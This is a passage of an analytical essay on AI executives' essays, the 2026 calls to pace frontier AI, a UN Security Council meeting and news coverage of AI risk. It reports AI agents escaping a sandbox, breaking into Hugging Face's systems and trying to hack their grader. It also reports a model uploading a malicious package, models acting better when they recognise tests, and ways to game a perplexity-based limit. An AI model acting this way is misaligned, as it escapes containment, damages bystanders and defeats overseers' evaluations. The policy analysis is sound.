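By June, Amodei wanted binding rules. He wrote that AI can go from a toy to a country of geniuses in the years Congress may need to pass a law, and that the evidence of danger had become undeniable. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose abilities had shown that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure through cyberattacks. He proposed treating the most powerful models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve before they fly. Outside experts would test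 each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. This is close to the licensing Altman requested in 2023 and later opposed.

Amodei wanted more caution in some areas than in others. Drug approval typically takes seven to eight years, and he asked regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. He also proposed insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, and a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.

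Mythos is good evidence that AI can find ways into computer systems, but it shows little about whether AI will escape control, and Amodei says only that such risks "may not be far behind". The comparison with aircraft also has a problem, because an AI model, unlike an aeroplane, may behave better when it is being tested. Amodei had described this problem himself in January. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and another model behaved worse when researchers altered it to believe that nobody was evaluating it. He concluded that such behaviour makes any testing before release much less certain. Five months later he made testing the condition for release without explaining how the testers would overcome this problem.

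### Essays as claims to authority

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) focused more on what the essays do for the companies than on whether they are right. He used the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed to compare countries. It means a shared vision of a desirable future, reached through science and technology, that institutions support and someone performs in public. One example is "Atoms for Peace", the American programme that promoted nuclear power. Such a vision includes an idea of who should be in charge, which people stop noticing once they take the vision for granted.

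Barkett, of Columbia University, compared *The Intelligence Age* with *Machines of Loving Grace*. Like the study of 14 texts by technology leaders, his is a critical discourse analysis, but he read two essays closely instead of counting sentences. He found four moves in both:

- **Self-exemption.** The author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei says that he dislikes leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts the defeat of most diseases.
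- **Teleological naturalisation.** The author presents AI as the next stage of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age, and Amodei writes that AI will speed humanity towards democratic values, "where humanity was already headed".
- **Qualified acknowledgement.** The author admits a risk, then continues as if it made no difference. Altman concedes that the story will not be entirely positive, but says the benefits are too great to forgo.
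- **Implicit indispensability.** The author hardly mentions his company, but describes a future that people cannot reach without companies like it.

Barkett concludes that such essays help create the authority they seem to rest on. A government that promotes nuclear power answers to voters, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic describe humanity's future without formal accountability to the people who will live in it. He does not accuse Altman or Amodei of bad faith. They are rivals with different styles, yet their essays share a structure, so he thinks their companies' position pushes them towards it. He proposes public forums in which the companies must present their interests as commercial and defend them against everyone else's.

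The point about accountability is sound, and it would hold even if every prediction in the essays came true. Amodei hopes that AI will make Africans richer, but no African voter had a say in the plan. There is less support for the claim that the companies' position compels their leaders to write this way. Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett concedes that no other company is in the same position to serve as a comparison. Altman and Amodei may also have adopted the same story because it pleases investors, an explanation that Barkett considers incomplete but not wrong.

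Barkett also gives Altman and Amodei little credit for their doubts. He considers an acknowledgement of uncertainty sincere only if it narrows the claims that follow, and he finds that Amodei's does not. But Amodei rejects a century of progress in one year because of the limits he lists, and his doubts about politics lead him to write that victory for democracy "is not assured". Barkett nonetheless presents the "eternal 1991" as a permanent triumph. The later essays also fit the pattern less well. In January 2026 Amodei discussed Anthropic's profit margins and valuation, and named AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power.

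### Inevitability and loss of control

Barkett's complaint that the essays make AI seem inevitable applies to Altman, who never discusses whether to build superintelligence. Amodei does discuss it, and in January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He reasoned that the recipe for AI is simple, that other companies would soon build whatever one company refused to, and that if every democracy stopped, autocracies would carry on because nobody could enforce an agreement. Quartz summarised his argument as the uncomfortable thesis that nobody in the AI race can be trusted to slow it down, and said his warning came from "a podium built out of venture capital".

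Amodei's own essays contain evidence against his claim that a substantial slowdown is untenable. He lists nuclear power and supersonic flight among the technologies that regulation or public fear has held back, so societies can restrain a technology that works. But neither offered a decisive military advantage, and fear did not stop countries from building nuclear bombs. His claim is harder to reconcile with his views that chips are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and that the United States can deny them to China for years. If a few governments control the supply of something every AI company needs, they have a means of enforcing a slowdown. Amodei partly recognised this when he suggested that democracies could "spend" their lead on building AI more carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, he asked the industry to slow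 down.

People who fear an AI takeover think the essays are too calm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but objected that he was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was for everything "to be not fine". *Dario Amodei’s “Machines of Loving Grace” sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans*, a forum post, reverses Amodei's scenario by imagining brilliant humans living in a data centre run by less intelligent beings. It asks whether the humans could plan carefully and take control of the outside world, perhaps through robots. If they could, Amodei's best case already carries the risk of an AI takeover.

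Amodei had set that danger aside in 2024 because his subject was what happens if things go well. In 2026 he addressed it and agreed that a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. But he denied that theory alone shows it would probably choose to. According to that theory, an AI trained to achieve many different goals will learn that power helps with all of them, and will then seek power everywhere. He replied that real models pick up a mixture of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, rather than pursuing one goal single-mindedly.

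That is relevant evidence, and the theorists have no comparable experience of training models. But it comes from models weaker than the ones he fears, and he expects hidden flaws to be especially likely to appear as AI becomes more powerful than people. He also writes that humanity's "odds are good". In a 2023 interview he had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, counting people's misuse of AI as well as loss of control. Those odds favour humanity, but no aviation authority would approve an aircraft with that level of risk, and aviation is his own model for regulating AI.

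Defenders of the essays value their openness. EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* compared the 2024 essay to a breath of fresh air because it offered hope alongside the risks. Amodei wrote there that everything he said "could very easily be wrong", and that he saw the essay as a starting point for a group of experts to write a better one. In 2026 he disclosed bad behaviour by Anthropic's models. He also reported that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. That spending is better evidence of concern than a statement would be.

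Sometimes the stated uncertainty does not match the argument. Near the start of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". A few paragraphs later he sees "a very strong chance" that powerful AI will arrive within the next few years, and his case for denying chips to China during those years depends on that prediction.

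## The call to slow AI development and the UN Security Council meeting of September 2026

Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI after AI models broke into the computers of several organisations over the summer of 2026. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and eleven days later he and Sam Altman took their warnings to the UN Security Council. Critics replied that nothing prevented the two men from slowing their own companies first.

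### The summer's break-ins

AI companies test a model's hacking ability by giving it targets inside a sandbox, a computer environment that is supposed to be sealed off. In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from its sandbox and entered the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Hugging Face's own reconstruction of the incident, in which the agents took about 17,600 actions over five days. That is about one every 25 seconds, which leaves people little time to intervene, a concern Norbert Wiener raised in 1959.

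Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to Amodei, they behaved like a devoted collective in which some sacrificed themselves for the group, and they tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. An agent that controls its own score can get full marks without doing the task, so this is also an example of the problem Wiener described, in which a machine pursues the stated objective instead of the intended one.

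Meta reported a similar case in August, and Anthropic had reported four by September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to conceal it.

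According to ABC News, some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. This is a good reason not to treat the break-ins as attempts to seize power, since the models were being tested on their hacking ability. But a well-aligned model would have stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. The companies' own care also matters. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

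In the days before Amodei's essay, two former Anthropic safety researchers said publicly that the existential threats from AI were getting too little attention. Their warning deserves more weight than a serving executive's because they had worked inside a frontier lab and no longer had to defend it. The warning was still a judgement about priorities, and the break-ins are firmer evidence because outsiders have examined them.

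### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He fears that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months, such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

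The second reason depends partly on the first. If AI were improving slowly, engineers would have time to correct the faults before a more dangerous group of agents appeared. Amodei gives no calculation for his forecast of six to twelve months, and taking over the internet is a much bigger task than entering one company's servers, especially when defenders also have AI. Readers can check the forecast soon, because the period runs from March to September 2027.

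His remedy, "pacing", does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.
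2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, as Nolan (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Everything else in the plan was a request to other companies or to governments.

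Amodei did not set a target speed. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. How much of a slowdown that requires depends on how close those levels are:

speed needed = time left at the present pace ÷ (time left + extra time)

If the critical level is two years away, gaining an extra year means working at two-thirds of the present speed. If it is six months away, the shorter of his estimates for the botnet, gaining an extra year means working at one-third. That would be a drastic change for any company, though Amodei assures readers that "progress will still seem fast". Progress could still seem fast after such a slowdown if AI sped up as much over the summer as he believes.

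Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is a good reason to expect more from a slowdown now, but a weaker reason to have rejected one in 2023, because the pause was meant partly to allow time to write shared safety rules and set up independent auditors. Neither task required more capable models, and both are now in his own plan.

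A slowdown would also do harm if it delayed the cures Amodei expects from AI. Even with a delay of one year, some patients would die waiting, as Marc Andreessen argued in 2023. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei accepts the harm from delay but does not estimate its size.

### Endorsements and objections

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. Their support required little of them, because the only step with immediate effect applied to Anthropic. Within about a week, both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The releases gave no evidence of a slowdown, but they were consistent with the plan, which would limit how fast labs improve their models rather than how often they release them. Both companies had also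 probably finished these models before the essay appeared.

David Sacks, a technology investor who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told the labs to slow down on their own if they wanted to and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quotes his post at length. Sacks argued that a lab faces massive product liability if its model enables a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. He thought that trading some power for reliability was good business after the Hugging Face incident. He concluded that the labs needed neither an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them form a cartel, nor a system of government approval.

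Sacks is right that a lab can delay its own model, as Meta had done with Muse, but the fastest lab sets the pace of progress. If three labs are level and two of them halve their speed, the best model a year later will be as capable as it would have been anyway, and it will belong to the lab that was least worried. A company acting alone can make its own products safer, but it cannot give everyone else more time to prepare. Customer choice also does not protect bystanders such as Hugging Face, which never chose to let OpenAI's agents in.

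His remark about a cartel has more merit. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a better product. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement among AI labs to slow development could resemble that one, and the leading labs could use it to protect their profits. This is a reason for governments to set the terms of any agreement, as Amodei's second step partly allows.

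Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. He told the UN General Assembly that the people who had warned about global warming were now saying that AI would kill everyone. The comparison does not support his case, because the planet has warmed much as climate scientists expected. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fears overblown.

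Trump's better argument is that the United States leads China and should keep its lead. If American labs were one year ahead and dropped to half speed while Chinese labs continued at the old American pace, the lead would shrink to six months after one year and disappear after two. Those two years at half speed would gain only one extra year, so gaining it would use up the whole lead. On these figures, coordinated pacing would sacrifice the American lead unless China slowed down too, although Amodei says it need not. He hopes to get China to slow down through negotiation and continued limits on exports of advanced chips.

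The quarrel with Trump is some evidence that Amodei meant what he wrote, since a chief executive who only wanted publicity could have found a safer way to get it. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and after the essay Trump singled Amodei out by name while mentioning the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

In an editorial, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, objected to Amodei's speaking on the subject at all. It told the industry's leaders to "shut up and code" and repeated a comparison with Robert Oppenheimer, who helped build the atomic bomb and then urged President Truman to put atomic energy under international control. Truman privately called him a "crybaby scientist". The objection has merit because nobody elected Amodei to decide how fast AI should advance, but he had asked governments to take part in that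 decision and written that society must have a say. The editorial was also inconsistent, since it began by agreeing with Sacks that Amodei should stop coding if he was so worried.

Senator Bernie Sanders considered Amodei's plan too weak, and it does allow training to continue at an unspecified speed. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of AI systems, questioned the evaluators' independence. Amodei cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks, but those supervisors work for the state, and a bank cannot remove them. METR's staff would need Anthropic's permission to be there, and the company could withdraw it if it disliked their findings. Amodei wants governments to require the same access at other labs. Such a law would prevent companies from removing evaluators, but the evaluators might still become less critical of people they work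 with every day.

### Before the Security Council

Leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, without the support of the United States or China. Soon afterwards, Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September. The next day France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

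Yoshua Bengio briefed the ambassadors and foreign ministers as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, also briefed them. OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face's servers that summer. The organisers had also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot to make statements.

"We could lose control of the future to AI", Altman said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if people managed it poorly. Their requests were modest compared with these warnings, and a lab could meet all of them without slowing down. Altman wanted international standards, "accurate and speedy" reports of incidents, and secure channels through which companies and governments could share them. Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons,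 to work out how to verify what models can do, and to establish common tests for misuse and loss of control.

Both men also promised to slow down when necessary, but left their own companies to judge when that was. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before, would do so again, and was not in a race that prevented it. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Sixteen months earlier, he had told a Senate committee that requiring government approval in advance would be disastrous. The two statements are compatible, because shared standards and incident reports do not let a government stop a model. However, he was asking for much less than the licensing requirement he had proposed in 2023.

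Bengio asked for licensing, with governments deciding which systems companies may build. He told the Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. He also rejected their explanation that competition keeps them from slowing down, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Sacks had made the same point about nine days earlier, but he wanted to leave the matter to customers and courts.

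Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour. He went further than this evidence when he called the dangers "real and imminent". The break-ins show that present models can act against instructions and do real damage, but a threat that no country could contain is still a forecast.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the executives that the world cannot rely on them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right", he said, and promised that Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. The comparison works better for chips than for models, because inspectors can count factories and data centres, much as they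 count uranium centrifuges, but anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new structure of global governance. He instead offered allies a share in the technology's benefits. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming cliques in the technology sector, forcing countries to take sides, and seeking "digital hegemony", without naming the powers he meant. He wanted countries to promote open-source models.

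The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarized China's position as a call for shared global governance. This sounds closer to Amodei's third step than the American position does, but open models make pacing harder because no evaluator can have a model withdrawn once its developer has published it for anyone to download. The American position was enough to prevent binding Council action regardless, since the United States can veto resolutions.

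### Promises and acts after the meeting

Six days later, Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House to sign an Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. They agreed that companies training frontier models should have four layers of control:

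- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways
- a separate internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all the others

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It imposed no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accepted that laws might eventually make sense. According to Basu, Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The outside auditor resembles Amodei's first step, but none of the four layers limits the speed of AI development. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had rejected a coordinated slowdown, could therefore sign the accord too.

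On the same day, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". A public company has to satisfy investors every quarter, but OpenAI voluntarily gave up an early chance to raise money by delaying. It gave up less than it might seem, since it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic continued with its plans to go public and warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies routinely list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning adds little to what Amodei had already said.

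That autumn, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, officials could use the hotline to explain the accident before Beijing mistook it for an act of war. The hotline is close to what Altman had requested at the UN and is the nearest thing to progress on Amodei's third step. None of these measures, nor the accord, legally required any frontier lab to slow down.

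Britain and the UN were still calling for international agreement on AI. On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods for verifying its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. Six days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

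### A speed limit and how to measure it

In November, Amodei (2026) turned his September plan into an outline for American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei reports that embedded evaluators have begun working with Anthropic, as the company promised in September. He says Anthropic has also taken first steps towards following the five principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them.

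*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's answers to two earlier objections. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. A lab that wanted regulation for its own protection would ask for the opposite on both points. Amodei also wants regulation in addition to liability, which Sacks had argued was enough. To restrain China by other means, he supports three bills, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

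Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks the danger is greater than Amodei does, agrees with these positions but doubts the strategy behind them. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

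Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. If the best available safety practices are still inadequate, the harm outweighs the benefit. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can set an example without being the leader, though a less powerful one. His case for staying at the front depends on how much more influence the leader has, which his story about recruits does not measure. He also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz fairly says that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

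A speed limit also requires a way to measure speed. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

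perplexity = 1 ÷ the average probability the model gave to each word that actually came next

The average here is a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities together and takes the root. A model that gives the correct word a probability of one in four every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. If the probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2. The measure is attractive because it reduces a model's general ability to a single number that a lab can calculate before anyone uses the model. A rule based on it could prohibit training below a certain perplexity until the safeguards were ready.

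Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A model could become much better at hacking this way without predicting text any better, so it would stay within the limit while growing more dangerous. A lab might also train a model to do badly on the texts that inspectors use, as some carmakers programmed their engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests.

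These are serious objections to using perplexity alone, but they do not rule out a limit that combines it with other tests. Nobody has yet agreed to follow the proposal, but Anthropic supported it in a small way by voluntarily publishing the figures, which OpenAI can compare with those for its own models.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Altman and Brockman made their pledge about human control during a public argument. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not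 to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The views of some employees are not a company's policy, and Altman and Wang had commercial reasons to let a rival look careless about human freedom.

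Amodei's distinction is enough to settle the easy cases. A passenger in a self-driving car trusts a machine with her life, but she still chooses where to go, and voters still set the traffic laws. The distinction is less helpful when officials keep the formal power to decide but stop using it. Suppose a health ministry asks an AI how to divide its budget among hospitals, finds the advice usually better than its own judgment, and after ten years no longer employs anyone who could do the work without the AI. Each budget was a separate task and the minister signed every one, but the ministry could now hardly refuse the advice.

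## Whom the news quotes and what the public believes

In November 2026, while AI executives argued about who should make humanity's decisions, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they trusted technology leaders to act in the public's best interests. Ludwig (2026), in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, reported that 33% had confidence in them, a lower share than for the other groups Pew asked about. Only 4% had a great deal of confidence and about two-thirds had little or none, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026).

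Two months earlier, however, 64% of Americans had told pollsters that AI was developing too quickly, which is close to what Amodei had just told his own industry. Many people evidently want AI to develop more slowly, as the executives do, but don't trust the executives. To understand why, it helps to know whose views on AI reach the public and what else people were hearing at the time.

### Whose voices reach the news

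In 2018 the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which studies journalism, analysed how British news outlets covered AI. Industry supplied 33% of the sources and academics 17%. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* adds that nearly 60% of the articles concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. This partly explains industry's share of the sources, because a reporter covering a product launch will naturally contact the company.

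Many of the academics in the news had ties to industry too. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States in connection with AI up to September 2019. The 49 scholars with an industry affiliation, 16% of the total, received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations.

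Per person, that is about 8.5 times as many mentions as other scholars received in Britain, and nearly 11 times as many in the United States. After adjusting for other factors, such as length of career, the researchers estimated gaps of about 35 times in Britain and 21 times in the United States, though they warned that their model was very uncertain. They found no significant relationship between a scholar's citations and news mentions.

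Twelve scholars accounted for 64.1% of all mentions, and nine of them had strong industry ties. More than half of the 300 never appeared in the news. Interviews with British technology journalists suggest some reasons. Reporters on a deadline go back to someone who speaks well, and some of them reuse quotations from press releases or other outlets, so one appearance tends to lead to more. Companies also have larger press offices than universities do.

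Industry jobs may not have made these scholars famous, since companies like to hire academics who are already prominent. The study also ended three years before ChatGPT, and it counted scholars rather than founders. But it helps explain how a founder's claim can go unchallenged. A reporter who quotes Musk or Altman and wants an independent expert to check the claim may find that the best-known experts work for another technology company.

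Before ChatGPT, the industry's prominence in the news led mostly to favourable coverage of AI. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was favourable and treated AI as an economic subject. Researchers in Canada found that technology reporting there was optimistic and included very few critical voices. Some coverage of generative AI has been darker. Nielsen mentions early research which found that British headlines swung between the promise of solving society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. He also mentions Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented reporting that puts claims about extinction first. But Nielsen thinks the larger fault overall is that reporters take the industry's claims about what AI can do at face value.

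### Which dangers the news covers

Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms would expect extinction to dominate reporting on AI's risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on this. It covers 31,252 English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

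That is too many to read, so they used the AI model GPT-4o to sort them. They first labelled 300 articles by hand, according to whether each described an effect of AI on people or society, and compared the model's answers with their own. The model scored 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement. It then found 20,935 articles describing such an effect, summarised the harmful effects, and assigned each to a category in a list of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

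The most common category was socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes lost jobs and data centres' energy use. In the United States, it came first in left-leaning outlets, while right-leaning outlets gave most space to criminals and other malicious users. Loss of control over AI, the danger that worries Amodei and Musk, belongs to a different category, so the news in these countries did not neglect present harms in favour of it.

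The study's researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, mostly because the rest were behind paywalls or no longer online. Officials and investors often read newspapers that charge for access, so the study may miss the coverage they see. The study also weights a front-page story about extinction the same as a short item about a chatbot.

For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to group millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 by topic, and interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identified three main debates about AI. The first is whether people design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge as developers add computing power. The second is whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind. The third is how people should use AI, and above all whether to speed up or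 slow down its development.

The pause letter of 2023 and Amodei's essay of 2026 are part of the third debate, which began before either. In a 2017 analysis cited by Anthis and colleagues, Fast and Horvitz examined 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside growing hope for its use in healthcare.

### Setting the agenda

Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the idea in 1972, arguing that the news has more influence over which issues people think about than over their opinions on those issues. If a newspaper runs ten stories a week about AI and one about water pipes, its readers will probably come to consider AI more important, though they may still disagree about whether to regulate it.

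Scholars disagree about how strong this effect is now. Lance Bennett and Shanto Iyengar argued in 2008 that no outlet can set a national agenda because people have so many sources to choose from and often pick ones that suit their existing views. But Adam Shehata and Jesper Strömbäck later found that in Sweden, the issues that traditional news media covered heavily came to seem more important to the public over time.

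Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied who was trying to set the agenda on AI in Sweden. They searched a newspaper archive for opinion articles published between January 2000 and 25 October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318, but only 74 were about AI. Three researchers divided these between them and judged whether each article's central argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. A short-term risk was a concrete problem, such as police using unreliable facial recognition. A long-term risk was hypothetical or threatened humanity's existence.

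| Author's affiliation | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academic together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Political | 0 | 3 | 9 |

(The totals that Bruinsma and colleagues give for the last four groups differ from the sums of these rows by one or two articles, which does not change the pattern.)

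Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, more than any other group, and most of the articles about long-term risk. In the British study, by contrast, industry supplied twice as many sources as academia. The difference may reflect the type of journalism more than the country, because professors can submit opinion articles themselves, whereas news reporters choose their sources. Swedish politicians wrote little about AI's risks and nothing about the long-term ones.

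The long-term warnings also came from very few people. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven articles, and no computer scientist wrote any. The Swedish media could call on Max Tegmark, a Swedish-born physicist well known for such warnings, whose institute organised the pause letter.

The number of articles began to rise in January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT and two months before the pause letter, so the letter cannot have started the increase, though it may have helped sustain it. Articles about short-term risks increased the most, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the letter drew attention away from those risks.

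The study covers only 74 articles, and the researchers did not report how often two of them would have classified the same article the same way. One of them, Moa Johansson, had written two of the articles herself, including one whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". She disclosed this, and a colleague classified both. More fundamentally, the researchers measured what elite writers put before the Swedish public but did not ask readers which issues they considered important, so the study cannot show whether the articles set the public's agenda.

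Even with a much larger count of articles, it would be hard to tell whether a public appeal or another event at about the same time drove the coverage. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a finding by Xian and others that coverage of generative AI peaks around major technical advances and policy debates. The pause letter appeared eight days after GPT-4, so a peak in late March 2023 could reflect either or both. The effect of the September 2026 appeals is just as hard to isolate, because Amodei published his essay three days after Anthropic's last disclosure of a break-in.

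### What Americans told the pollsters

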